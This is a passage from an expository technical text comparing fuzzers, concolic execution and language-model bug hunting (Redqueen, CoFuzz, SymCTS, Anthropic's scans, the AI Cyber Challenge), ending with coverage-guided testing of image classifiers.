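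Redqueen treats a comparison as a likely checksum if one side comes from the file, neither side is a constant, and the values change when Redqueen randomizes the file. It replaces these comparisons in memory with ones that always succeed, and the fuzzer continues with the altered program. Suppose it finds the file "01234567abcdefghRQ", which reaches the bug only because both checks are disabled. The inner check requires 163, the sum of the codes for "R" (82) and "Q" (81), so Redqueen writes 163 into the second group of eight bytes. This changes the outer sum from 967 to 326, and Redqueen writes 326 into the first group. It then runs the original program on the file to confirm that it reaches the bug.

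The order of repairs matters because fixing an inner checksum changes the outer one. Redqueen starts with the check the program performs last and works out a different order if that fails. If it can't repair a file, it discards the file and restores the check responsible.

Unlike Driller, Redqueen lets the fuzzer mutate inputs freely behind such checks. It disables the checks and repairs only the files that produce new coverage. The older tool TaintScope also disabled checks, but used symbolic execution to repair the files.

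### When the program calculates with the input

Copying fails if the program transforms the input too much before comparing it. An example is the condition

```c
if (7 * x + 3 == 864195)
```

If `x` is 5, the program compares 38 with 864,195. Redqueen searches the input file for 38, but the file contains only the 5. Writing 864,195 into `x` wouldn't pass the check either. A solver can rearrange the formula and return 123,456.

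The fuzzer Angora handles such conditions without an SMT solver. It combines taint tracking with gradient descent, as Jiang, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Evaluating and Improving Hybrid Fuzzing* (2023). Taint tracking follows input bytes through the program to see which conditions they affect. Gradient descent changes a value step by step to reduce an error, which here is the difference between the two sides of the condition. That difference starts at 864,157 and falls by 7 whenever `x` rises by 1. In this simple case, dividing 864,157 by 7 gives the whole distance, 123,451, which takes `x` from 5 to 123,456. More complicated formulas require repeated steps.

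Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, but a good hash function's output changes unpredictably with every bit of its input, so a smaller error in one run doesn't help in the next. Aschermann and colleagues note that Angora can't handle checksums and needs source code.

Another approach keeps the concolic executor but replaces the SMT solver. Dresel, Payer and colleagues, in *It's Not You, It's Me* (2026), describe Fuzzy-SAT as a fast approximate solver that applies fuzzing-like techniques to the formulas. For the condition above, such a solver could mutate `x` and check whether the formula holds, without running the program each time. Like QSYM's optimistic solving, this approach cannot prove a path impossible.

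Some conditions defeat all of these methods. If a program compares the cryptographic hash of a password with a stored constant, the hash doesn't appear in the input, so a fuzzer has nothing there to replace. The difference between the hash and the constant also has no useful slope to follow. A solver would have to reverse the hash function, and cryptographers design these functions to make that infeasible.

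### What Redqueen achieved

Redqueen found all but two of the 2,265 bugs planted in LAVA-M, along with 337 that the benchmark's creators had considered unreachable. QSYM had found 1,368 in its own published test, with the same five-hour limit. In the median run, Redqueen needed less than half an hour per program. Most of the planted bugs therefore don't require a solver, so QSYM's large margin on this benchmark is much weaker evidence for constraint solving.

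Aschermann and colleagues also tested eight programs from GNU binutils, a collection of tools for compiled code that includes `ar`. They compared Redqueen with KLEE, laf-intel and several other fuzzers in five ten-hour runs each. Redqueen reached the most basic blocks on all eight programs. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except those with laf-intel on one program and the AFL variant AFLFast on another.

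All tools started from a single file of printable characters, so much of the task was passing the file format checks, which favours a tool built for such checks. The experiment also didn't include a modern hybrid. KLEE ran alone, Driller couldn't run these programs, and QSYM wasn't tested. The results show that copying values is better than pure symbolic execution at getting into these programs from a poor seed, but not that it can replace the solver in a hybrid.

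Redqueen also found 65 new bugs, ten of them in two Linux file-system drivers. These drivers run inside the kernel, where a symbolic executor would have to model a particularly large environment.

### Seven hybrids on fifteen programs

In a broader comparison, Jiang and colleagues ran seven hybrids and three ordinary fuzzers on 15 real programs, with the same seeds for every tool. They averaged the results of five 24-hour runs. They gave each ordinary fuzzer two cores because the hybrids used one for fuzzing and one for concolic execution. They counted Angora as a hybrid because it has the same purpose, although they note that it isn't a typical one.

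| Tool | Type | Edges, average per program | Unique crashes, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QSYM | hybrid | 5,763 | 147 |
| Pangolin | hybrid | 5,561 | 127 |
| Angora | hybrid | 5,517 | 129 |
| MEUZZ | hybrid | 5,422 | 123 |
| Eclipser | hybrid | 5,323 | 107 |
| DigFuzz | hybrid | 5,321 | 105 |
| Intriguer | hybrid | 5,254 | 119 |
| AFL++ | ordinary | 5,180 | 128 |
| FairFuzz | ordinary | 5,171 | 116 |
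| AFL | ordinary | 5,061 | 109 |

Every hybrid reached more edges on average than every ordinary fuzzer. QSYM reached 11% more than AFL++, and the other six reached between 1% and 7% more. But AFL++ produced more crashes than five of the seven hybrids did, and even plain AFL produced more than Eclipser and DigFuzz.

The study also contradicts several earlier results. The papers on Intriguer, MEUZZ and Pangolin had reported 12%, 7% and 22% more edges than QSYM. On the programs these papers share with the new study, QSYM beat Intriguer by 4% and MEUZZ by 10%, and was practically level with Pangolin. Angora's advantage over AFL shrank from 27% to 9%. Jiang and colleagues had to rebuild DigFuzz and Pangolin from their papers because the code wasn't public, so an imperfect copy could explain part of the difference for those two.

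The clearest case for a solver seems to be `jhead`, a program that reads the data a camera stores in a photo. It compares four bytes with the word "Exif" before it processes this data. All three ordinary fuzzers stopped at 304 edges, while QSYM passed the check and reached 885. QSYM also produced 16 crashes in `jhead`, compared with five for AFL++. That difference accounts for 11 of the 19 crashes in QSYM's overall lead over AFL++.

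But laf-intel and Redqueen can pass a comparison with a fixed four-byte word without a solver. AFL++ offers both techniques as options, so Jiang and colleagues had probably left them off. Redqueen had found 13 new bugs in an earlier version of `jhead`, so QSYM's lead in crashes might have been much smaller against AFL++ with both options on. QSYM still leads in coverage by 10.5% on the 14 programs other than `jhead`, but nobody checked how many of those additional edges also lie behind simple comparisons.

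### CoFuzz and the choice of branches

Jiang and colleagues tried to find out why the hybrids gained so little. Replacing AFL with AFL++ in QSYM added only 79 edges on average. They then measured how much of the concolic executor's work the fuzzer duplicated. If C is the set of edges that the concolic executor discovered and F the set that the fuzzer discovered, the duplicated share is

|F ∩ C| / |C|

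On average, the fuzzer also found 65% of the edges that QSYM's executor found, the lowest share of the seven tools, and 92% of those that Eclipser's found. The executor needs more computation than the fuzzer, but it works on every condition along a path, including easy ones, and the two exchange discoveries only occasionally. On `jhead`, where the fuzzer couldn't pass the decisive check, QSYM's share was zero.

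Their own hybrid, CoFuzz, builds on QSYM and selects individual branches for the solver:

1. CoFuzz lists the branches where the tests have taken one side but not the other.
2. A simple statistical model predicts how much new coverage each would bring. It considers, for example, how many bytes the program compares and how many mutated inputs have already reached the branch without taking the other side.
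3. The solver works on the branches with the highest predictions.
4. CoFuzz calculates the range of values that the path allows for each part of the input, and samples new inputs from these ranges. The samples are therefore less likely than ordinary mutations to undo what the solver achieved.
5. The resulting gains in coverage go back into the model.

CoFuzz reached 6,703 edges on average, 32.44% more than AFL and 16.31% more than QSYM, and it beat both on all 15 programs. It averaged 6,400 edges with only its better selection and 6,188 with only its sampling. CoFuzz also found 37 previously unknown bugs that the other hybrids all missed.

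These gains are much larger than those from changing the fuzzer, so the choice of branches probably matters a good deal. However, Jiang and colleagues designed CoFuzz after analysing the other tools on the same 15 programs. Their study shows that such advantages can shrink considerably when somebody else repeats the comparison, and nobody else has yet done so for CoFuzz.

### Concolic execution without a fuzzer

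Dresel and colleagues think hybrids have a different problem, because the fuzzer's coverage rule discards many inputs that took the solver a lot of computation to produce. Their example is a program that reads 32-bit and 64-bit ELF files, the standard format for Linux programs, and has a bug that only 64-bit files trigger. If the fuzzer produces a valid 32-bit file first, that file covers the shared code that checks the section headers. A 64-bit file that later gets equally far takes no new edge in the shared code, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it and can't develop it into one that triggers the bug.

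Their tool, SymCTS, is a concolic executor based on SymCC that works without a fuzzer and uses a finer rule for keeping inputs. For each pair of branches, it records the smallest and largest number of times the second branch ran in inputs that also ran the first. If branch B runs twice in one input that takes branch A and four times in another, the entry for A and B is (2, 4). A third input that takes A and runs B three times leaves the entry unchanged, but one that runs B five times changes it to (2, 5), so SymCTS keeps that input. In the ELF example, SymCTS keeps the 64-bit file because the combination of the 64-bit branch and the shared code is new.

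The table grows with the square of the program's size, so a program with 10,000 branches has 100 million pairs. Dresel and colleagues consider the method impractical for something as large as Chrome. The method is also too slow for a fuzzer that runs thousands of inputs a second. A concolic executor produces far fewer inputs, so it has time to examine each one more closely.

SymCTS was compared with AFL++ and with hybrids that combine AFL++ with SymCC or SymSan. Each run lasted 96 hours on FuzzBench, Google's open platform for testing fuzzers on the same real programs. AFL++ and the hybrids reached more code than SymCTS on most programs. On lcms, a colour-management library, SymCTS was ahead of AFL++ throughout, and on the networking software OpenThread it overtook every other tool after about 80 hours. On an image library, it led AFL++ and the SymSan hybrid for a while at around 30 hours.

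Concolic execution alone is therefore the weaker method on most of these programs, even with a modern engine and four days of running time. Its occasional wins suggest that hybrids don't yet make full use of their solvers. Dresel and colleagues propose a hybrid in which SymCTS keeps its own corpus and takes inputs from the fuzzer mainly when it gets stuck.

They also tested QSYM's optimistic solving, which guesses an input from the last condition alone. Without it, SymCTS reached 19% fewer edges in the median program. The technique is therefore useful even without a fuzzer, because SymCTS can run each new input itself.

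### Why the rankings are fragile

Fuzzing depends on chance, so two runs of the same tool can differ greatly. When Dresel and colleagues compared SymCTS with Marco, another concolic executor, on the video library OpenH264, SymCTS reached between 1,377 and 6,174 edges and Marco reached between 375 and 1,479. SymCTS was clearly better overall, but its worst run reached fewer edges than Marco's best, so a comparison based on one run of each could have put it behind.

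A few repetitions don't entirely solve this. Suppose two equally good tools run three times each. If we consider only which tool produced each result, the six results can fall in 20 orders. In two of these, every run of one tool beats every run of the other, so this happens by chance one time in ten. With five runs each there are 252 orders, and the chance falls below 1%. Dresel and colleagues used three runs in their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used five, and the SymCC experiments on real programs used 30. Klees and colleagues had raised such questions of experimental design and statistics in 2018.

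The choice of seeds can also reverse a ranking. Dresel and colleagues compared the full version of SymCTS with a version that uses simpler rules for coverage and for choosing inputs. On the network tool tcpdump, with the seeds supplied by the benchmark, the full version reached 11,586 edges and the simpler one 10,321. With a much larger collection from years of fuzzing, the full version reached 9,331 and the simpler one 11,000. The full version did worse with the large collection than with no real seeds, perhaps because it chose poorly among so many files. Across all programs, the median gain from the full version's finer coverage rule fell from 10% without real seeds to 0.6% with the large collection. An advantage measured without real seeds may therefore be small on a project that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years.

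Published figures for the same tool can differ even more between papers. For QSYM on `readelf`, which displays the contents of ELF files, Jiang and colleagues found three papers reporting 1,244, 6,012 and 8,402 edges, and measured 9,512 themselves. They attribute the differences to hardware and seeds. A new tool that reaches 7,000 edges could look much better or much worse than QSYM, depending on which figure its developers use.

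The choice of test programs also affects the results. Dresel and colleagues now regard LAVA-M and the Cyber Grand Challenge programs as outdated. In the study of 15 programs, QSYM's executor covered almost 2,000 more edges than AFL++ in the XML library libxml2, which accounted for more than a fifth of its total lead. A benchmark without that library would have shown a smaller advantage.

Crash counts don't show which fuzzer finds more bugs, because many crashes can have the same cause and some aren't bugs at all. CoFuzz produced 456 "unique" crashes, which Jiang and colleagues traced by hand to 42 bugs. Aschermann and colleagues found that most of the crashes Redqueen, laf-intel and AFLFast reported on binutils came from inputs that exceeded the fuzzer's memory limit. On the program `objdump`, some of Redqueen's crashes were real bugs, but none of those from laf-intel or AFLFast were.

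Researchers often measure coverage instead of counting bugs, because many runs find none. Aschermann and colleagues defend this by arguing that no fuzzer can find a bug in code it never executes. But the two measures can rank tools very differently. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, AFL++ came eighth out of ten in coverage and third in crashes. On the image library libjpeg, Eclipser covered 9% more edges than AFL but produced 22 crashes to AFL's 36. Coverage is a reasonable measure of how well a tool passes hard branches, but a much weaker measure of how well it finds bugs in code it has already executed many times, such as the faulty division in Morales's web server.

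## Language models as bug finders

People can still find bugs by reading source code that a fuzzer has already run many times, and since about 2024 they have also used language models for this. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, including source code, to predict how a text continues. Unlike a symbolic executor, it doesn't need a formula for each instruction or a hand-written substitute for the operating system, but it gives no guarantee that its answer is right.

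An early example is Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's security researchers and its AI laboratory DeepMind. In November 2024 Google reported that the system had found a memory error in the database SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. Google's researchers then fuzzed SQLite for 150 CPU-hours without finding the bug. OSS-Fuzz had also missed it, but its harness did not include the affected extension, so the case is evidence of the limits of harnesses as much as of the value of reading code.

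### Propose a bug, then run the program

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how the AI company Anthropic searches for bugs with its own models, which it calls Claude:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet may get a 5.
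3. Many copies of the model start in parallel, each on a different file, with a short instruction to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads code, proposes a fault, and runs the program to test the idea, with a debugger if necessary.
4. Each copy reports either that it found no bug or how to reproduce the one it found.
5. Another copy reads the reports and filters out trivial ones.

For memory errors, AddressSanitizer is the oracle. In the `check` function, a model could infer that `buf` has eight bytes, that line 7 writes to a ninth, and that `x` must be 0xdeadbeef to reach that line. It would then write a test with that value, and the sanitizer would stop the program at line 7. If the model had miscounted the bytes, the test would end normally and would not confirm the bug.

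A constraint solver would derive the same value from an exact formula. A model works from the text of the code and, unlike a solver, can't prove that a path is impossible. For this reason, *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), which asks models for tests that follow 509 given paths, runs every test to see which path the program takes.

A language model can skip steps that a solver has to express in full, such as decompression. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) explains that a concolic tool abandons a path if the solver times out, even when a solution exists. A model can recognize the compression format and write a short script that compresses the data the program should receive.

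As with QSYM's optimistic solving, testing eliminates the wrong guesses. Most attempts find nothing, so the method is also a search. Anthropic's researchers ran the model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000 in total, or about $20 a run on average. The run that found the most serious bug cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

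### Old bugs in well-tested code

That bug had been in OpenBSD's network code for 27 years and let an attacker crash the machine remotely. To trigger it, the attacker had to send a number that was below one limit and above another. Both seemingly contradictory conditions could be met because the code compared 32-bit numbers by subtracting them, and a large enough difference wraps around and changes sign. A solver handles such arithmetic exactly and would probably have found a suitable number at once if given the two conditions. It was harder to pick these lines out of a whole operating system and notice that a missing check elsewhere let such numbers through.

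Another bug was in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The table holds 16-bit numbers, and 65,535 means "no slice", but the slice counter isn't limited to 16 bits. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice is number 65,535, so the decoder treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside the buffer.

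According to Anthropic, automated tools had executed the faulty line five million times without catching this bug, which became a vulnerability in 2010. AFL's design suggests why they missed it. Any ordinary video runs the line, and AFL puts all execution counts of 128 or more into one bucket, so it would discard a file with 60,000 slices if it already had a similar one with 200. A concolic executor would have to follow a path with tens of thousands of iterations through the slice code, whereas a reader of the code only has to notice that one number has 16 bits and the other has 32.

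Carlini and colleagues considered the FFmpeg bug hard to exploit, so it is better evidence of what fuzzers miss than of danger to users. They also chose which successes to publish. A broader test consisted of one run on each of about 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. Claude Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity classes, or roughly one for every twelve entry points, while two earlier models produced about 250 to 275 each. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company did not compare the models with a fuzzer given the same budget.

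### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest for automatic bug finders, the AI Cyber Challenge, shows more clearly how models and fuzzers work together. It ran from 2023 to 2025, and its seven finalists had to find and repair bugs in real open-source software, whereas the 2016 contest used specially written programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the teams' code and the contest's records in *SoK*. The group includes members of three finalist teams and of the company that ran the contest, so their review is well informed but not independent.

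In the final, the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects, including the network tools curl and Wireshark, and contained 63 planted bugs, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of the bugs by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. In 32 tasks, the systems had to examine one recent change to a project, and in the other 16 they had to examine the whole project. An input that triggered a bug earned up to two points, and a correct patch earned up to six.

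DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, the share found was 37%. The 43 patched bugs were 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the bugs found. The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects.

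The three leading teams divided the work as follows:

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzers | OSS-Fuzz's and several added ones | OSS-Fuzz's | OSS-Fuzz's |
| Concolic execution | SymCC for C, own engine for Java | none | none |
| Language models | seeds, mutators, dictionaries, suspected bugs, triggering inputs | seeds, triggering inputs | seeds, suspected bugs, triggering inputs |
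| Cloud computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |

All seven teams ran fuzzers in parallel, and six used models to write seeds, usually as Python scripts that generate the files. Five had models write inputs aimed at particular bugs and passed these to their fuzzers, including failed attempts, because mutation might turn a near miss into a crash. Three teams also passed information from their fuzzers to their models, such as which code the fuzzers had reached.

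Only Team Atlanta used concolic execution, whereas almost every competitor had used symbolic execution in 2016. Teams now used language models for much of what the solver had done to get the fuzzer past difficult checks. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, but this is little evidence about the value of concolic execution, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the systems with individual parts removed and they attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. They suspect that one Wireshark task, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, crippled the systems in second and third place.

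The seven teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, and the slides define a task as any successful input, patch, assessment of a bug report, or set of linked findings. Dividing the total spending by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. The $152 average therefore probably counts many duplicates. One team submitted over 1,200 inputs for a single bug. Dividing by 590 instead gives an average of $608.

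### How much plain fuzzing would have found

Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the harnesses that could reach the planted bugs. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and combined the results of three runs. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 bugs, with 30 of the 40 in C and only four of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often had to satisfy complicated format rules, and many of the Java bugs made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

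The contest systems found 22 of the 29 bugs that this fuzzing missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks with a recent change, which a model could read and then write an input for directly. To reach others, an input had to get past text patterns, compressed data or encoded web addresses. Zhang and colleagues credit the models for most of this advantage. Their best evidence is that three teams using little more than a model and basic fuzzing each found several bugs that fuzzing alone had missed.

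DARPA's total of 54 implies that the systems together found 32 of the 34 bugs that fuzzing could find. Individual systems missed many of these bugs, mostly for mundane reasons. For example, some bugs crashed the program only on a second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded the inputs that triggered them.

The fuzzing experiment took 8,906 CPU-hours. At an assumed five cents per CPU-hour, that is about $445, or $13 per bug found. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and submitted 43 correct triggering inputs, or about $2,400 per input. The comparison favors fuzzing, because the experimenters already knew which harnesses could reach a bug, while Team Atlanta also had to search other code and write patches. Even so, it would make little sense to spend money on using a model to find bugs that a fuzzer can find overnight.

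Neither method found certain bugs. For two of these, the input had to pass through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, and the models' small errors accumulated from step to step. In one of the two, the scrambling used only XOR and shift operations, which a solver computes exactly. This suggests that solvers could still complement models, although the contest did not measure how much they would add.

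### How many of the reports are real?

Until recently, maintainers had good reason to distrust bug reports from language models. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the early ones "appalling" in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). He said the reports Anthropic later sent were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people", especially when they included a working demonstration.

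By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had published these counts for its search of open-source software:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the total. The sample was probably not random, since reviewers may have received the most promising candidates first. Echo, a security company, raised this objection to an earlier batch in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). If only half of the other 31,590 candidates were real bugs, the overall rate would be 57%.

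The definition of a confirmed finding is also broad. It includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In November the company lowered three of its totals, mainly because it had reported many bugs more than once. No outside firm reviewed 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers.

The models' severity ratings are less reliable than their claims that a bug exists. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives less favourable figures from a larger sample a month later. Of 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real bugs, but only 62.4% deserved that rating.

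Echo looked at 27 findings with entries in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities. The model had rated eight critical, and maintainers and independent scorers agreed with one of those ratings. In one case where they disagreed with the model's rating, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential. The source code doesn't show how people protect such credentials in practice, so a model that reads only the code can easily overrate the danger.

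The security expert Bruce Schneier was sceptical of the whole programme in June. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he objected that almost none of the bugs had a patch, that Anthropic withheld details, and that Mythos was no better than other models. Anthropic has since published more details, including a list of repaired bugs with their public identifiers. The 629 patches are still only 12% of the reports. This reflects the shortage of people at least as much as the quality of the reports, because somebody has to check each report, then write and release a fix.

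A more independent test comes from a developer known as pancake, who maintains radare2 largely alone, as a hobby. radare2 is a toolkit of over a million lines of code for analysing compiled programs. He had tested it for years with static analysis, fuzzing and AddressSanitizer, and early in 2026 he had fixed everything that a rival system from OpenAI found. In the autumn, he received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner, each with a way to reproduce the bug. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) writes that he could test every report and spotted no false positives.

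This is strong evidence that models find real bugs that years of ordinary fuzzing missed. It doesn't show that Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's, since the second tool could report only bugs the first hadn't already found. It also doesn't show that models are good at fixing bugs, because the proposed patches often removed the symptom but not the cause, or missed the same mistake in nearby code.

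### Models that write harnesses and seeds

Other researchers use models to write harnesses for fuzzers. The missing harnesses in GStreamer show how much this could matter. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) presents QuartetFuzz, which writes harnesses for libFuzzer. The paper compares these with the human-written OSS-Fuzz harnesses in 100 cases, with ten runs of ten minutes each and no seeds. QuartetFuzz's harness covered more lines in 17 cases and fewer in 11, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

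Each harness cost $1.65, so 139 harnesses, the number OpenSSL has, would cost about $230. Four of the 100 covered no code, which a developer can detect with a short test run. It is harder to tell whether the model does equally well on code that nobody has fuzzed, because the human-written harnesses are public and it may have seen some of them in training.

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) looks at whether generated harnesses are useful for fuzzing a particular function. Its tool, HarnessAgent, outperformed the alternatives it was compared with. In one hour of fuzzing, 75% of its harnesses reached the intended function and increased coverage there, while 12.5% never reached it.

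Models can also supply the seeds. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) describes G²Fuzz, in which a model writes Python programs that generate files in binary formats. AFL++ mutates the files, and when it stops making progress, G²Fuzz calls the model again, much as Driller calls its solver when its fuzzer gets stuck.

Cottontail, the extension of SymCC mentioned earlier, uses a language model for part of the solver's work in concolic execution. Tu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation* that conventional solvers produce many inputs with invalid syntax. For example, if a condition requires an XML file to contain a particular keyword, a solver may write the keyword into the file and leave the rest unchanged, so the parser soon rejects it. Cottontail's model first satisfies the condition, then fills in the surrounding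 text to make a valid document. The tool also uses the input's structure to choose which conditions to solve, and uses the model to generate new seeds when testing stops reaching new code.

Few tools in the academic literature still combine detailed program analysis with learning from test runs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) surveyed 55 peer-reviewed studies and found that tools that did one seldom did the other. However, the survey excluded preprints and technical reports, where much of the newest work appears.

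### What remains for fuzzers

Fuzzing is still far cheaper per test. An average model run on OpenBSD cost $20, which would buy 1.4 billion fuzzing runs at five cents per CPU-hour and 1,000 runs a second. That ratio is Böhme and Paul's c, the cost of a targeted test relative to a random one. When c is that high, models are a wasteful way to cover common behaviour, but they can be worth the money on rare inputs. Blind fuzzing would need about $60 of computing to find the bug in `check`, so a $20 model run would break even if it succeeded one time in three. Redqueen would find the same bug in well under a minute, so it is the better choice when a plain comparison guards the bug.

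Models compare best with fuzzers on price where a fuzzer gets no useful feedback, as with the slice counter in FFmpeg. The two methods find mostly different bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so a project that dropped its fuzzers would probably miss some bugs. Anthropic has not presented its service as a replacement for fuzzing. Its free scanner for open-source projects, launched in October 2026, was inspired by OSS-Fuzz, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*.

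Reasoning about code has therefore become more important again, but mostly without the solver's guarantees, so it depends heavily on an oracle to check the results. An earlier Claude model reported 112 memory errors in Firefox, and all of them were real because a sanitizer had already rejected its mistaken guesses. Models can also find bugs that don't cause crashes, such as the login checks on Anthropic's list that an attacker could bypass and the certificates that one could forge. No sanitizer detects these in general, so somebody has to decide what the program should have done.

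That work is now the bottleneck. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that after five months only 9.8% of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer. The new scanner avoids the delay by sending reports without human review, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its own capacity to validate findings still limits the programme. When pancake followed up on the 372 reports with the help of other models, he got about 1,500 findings, including duplicates, and checked each new one by hand.

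## Image classifiers: coverage-guided tests, gradient attacks and solvers

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to a picture. Testers know part of what it should do, because the label should stay the same when the pixels change too slightly for a person to notice. With this rule as the oracle, nobody has to judge each test by hand, and researchers have tried both fast search and exact reasoning on the same classifiers.

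Most image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights set during training, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Two neurons are enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose that x is the brightness of a picture of a stop sign, from 0 to 10, and that a network computes

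h₁ = max(0, x − 4)

h₂ = max(0, 6 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 3

The network recognizes the sign if y is above zero, so it fails at every brightness from 3 to 7.

### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage: the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. With a threshold of zero, three tests of the small network give these results:

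| Test | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | right | 50% |
| x = 9 | 5 | 0 | 2 | right | 100% |
| x = 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | wrong | 100% |

The first two tests reach full coverage without a failure, and the third fails without adding any coverage.

Pei and colleagues needed a new measure of coverage because a neural network has few explicit branches and performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. AFL's record of jumps between blocks would therefore stop changing almost immediately.

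DeepXplore takes an image and several networks that perform the same task. It calculates how each pixel affects the networks' outputs, then changes the image step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate more neurons. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement serves as the oracle. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average about one a second on a laptop. Given a picture of a bend, one driving network steered left, but it steered right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

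These results are weak evidence for neuron coverage, because DeepXplore also searches directly for disagreement between networks. Pei and colleagues compare rare network behaviour to a branch that requires 0xdeadbeef. In their example, a network mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so an ordinary face and a red car would already have activated both neurons, and the clown would not increase coverage.

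### A signal that soon runs out

Nearly full neuron coverage is also very easy to reach. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) reports that Sun and colleagues got close to 100% coverage of a handwritten-digit classifier with 25 random images. Even if each image activated only a random 10% of the neurons, 25 images would together activate about 93% of them (1 − 0.9^25). A fuzzer that keeps only inputs with new coverage would then have almost nothing left to keep, although it had tried very few of the possible images.

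In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues changed existing attack methods to reward higher coverage, and found that the resulting tests exposed fewer defects and looked less natural. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also argues that high coverage doesn't show that a testing method is effective. Researchers have proposed many refinements, such as dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counting how many the tests reach. These refinements are still debated, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) is a critical review of a criterion that works layer by layer.

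Counting combinations of neurons instead would bring back path explosion. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2^300 patterns of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these patterns are impossible, but a fuzzer that kept every input that produced a new pattern could keep nearly every input it tried.

TensorFuzz, a fuzzer by Odena and Goodfellow, treats the outputs of selected neurons as the coordinates of a point, and keeps an input if its point is farther than a set limit from every earlier point. In the small network, the tests x = 1 and x = 9 give the points (0, 5) and (5, 0). The failing test gives (1, 1), about 4.1 away from both, so TensorFuzz would keep it with a limit of 3. The user has to find a suitable limit by trial, because TensorFuzz keeps almost every input if the limit is very small and almost none if it is very large.

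One TensorFuzz experiment used a digit classifier with a deliberately added unsafe calculation that produced a NaN ("not a number") for rare inputs. TensorFuzz found such an input in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Another experiment compared a classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy rounded to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 standard test images, but for about 70% of the images it started from, TensorFuzz found a nearby image on which they disagreed. Random search found none with the same number of mutations.

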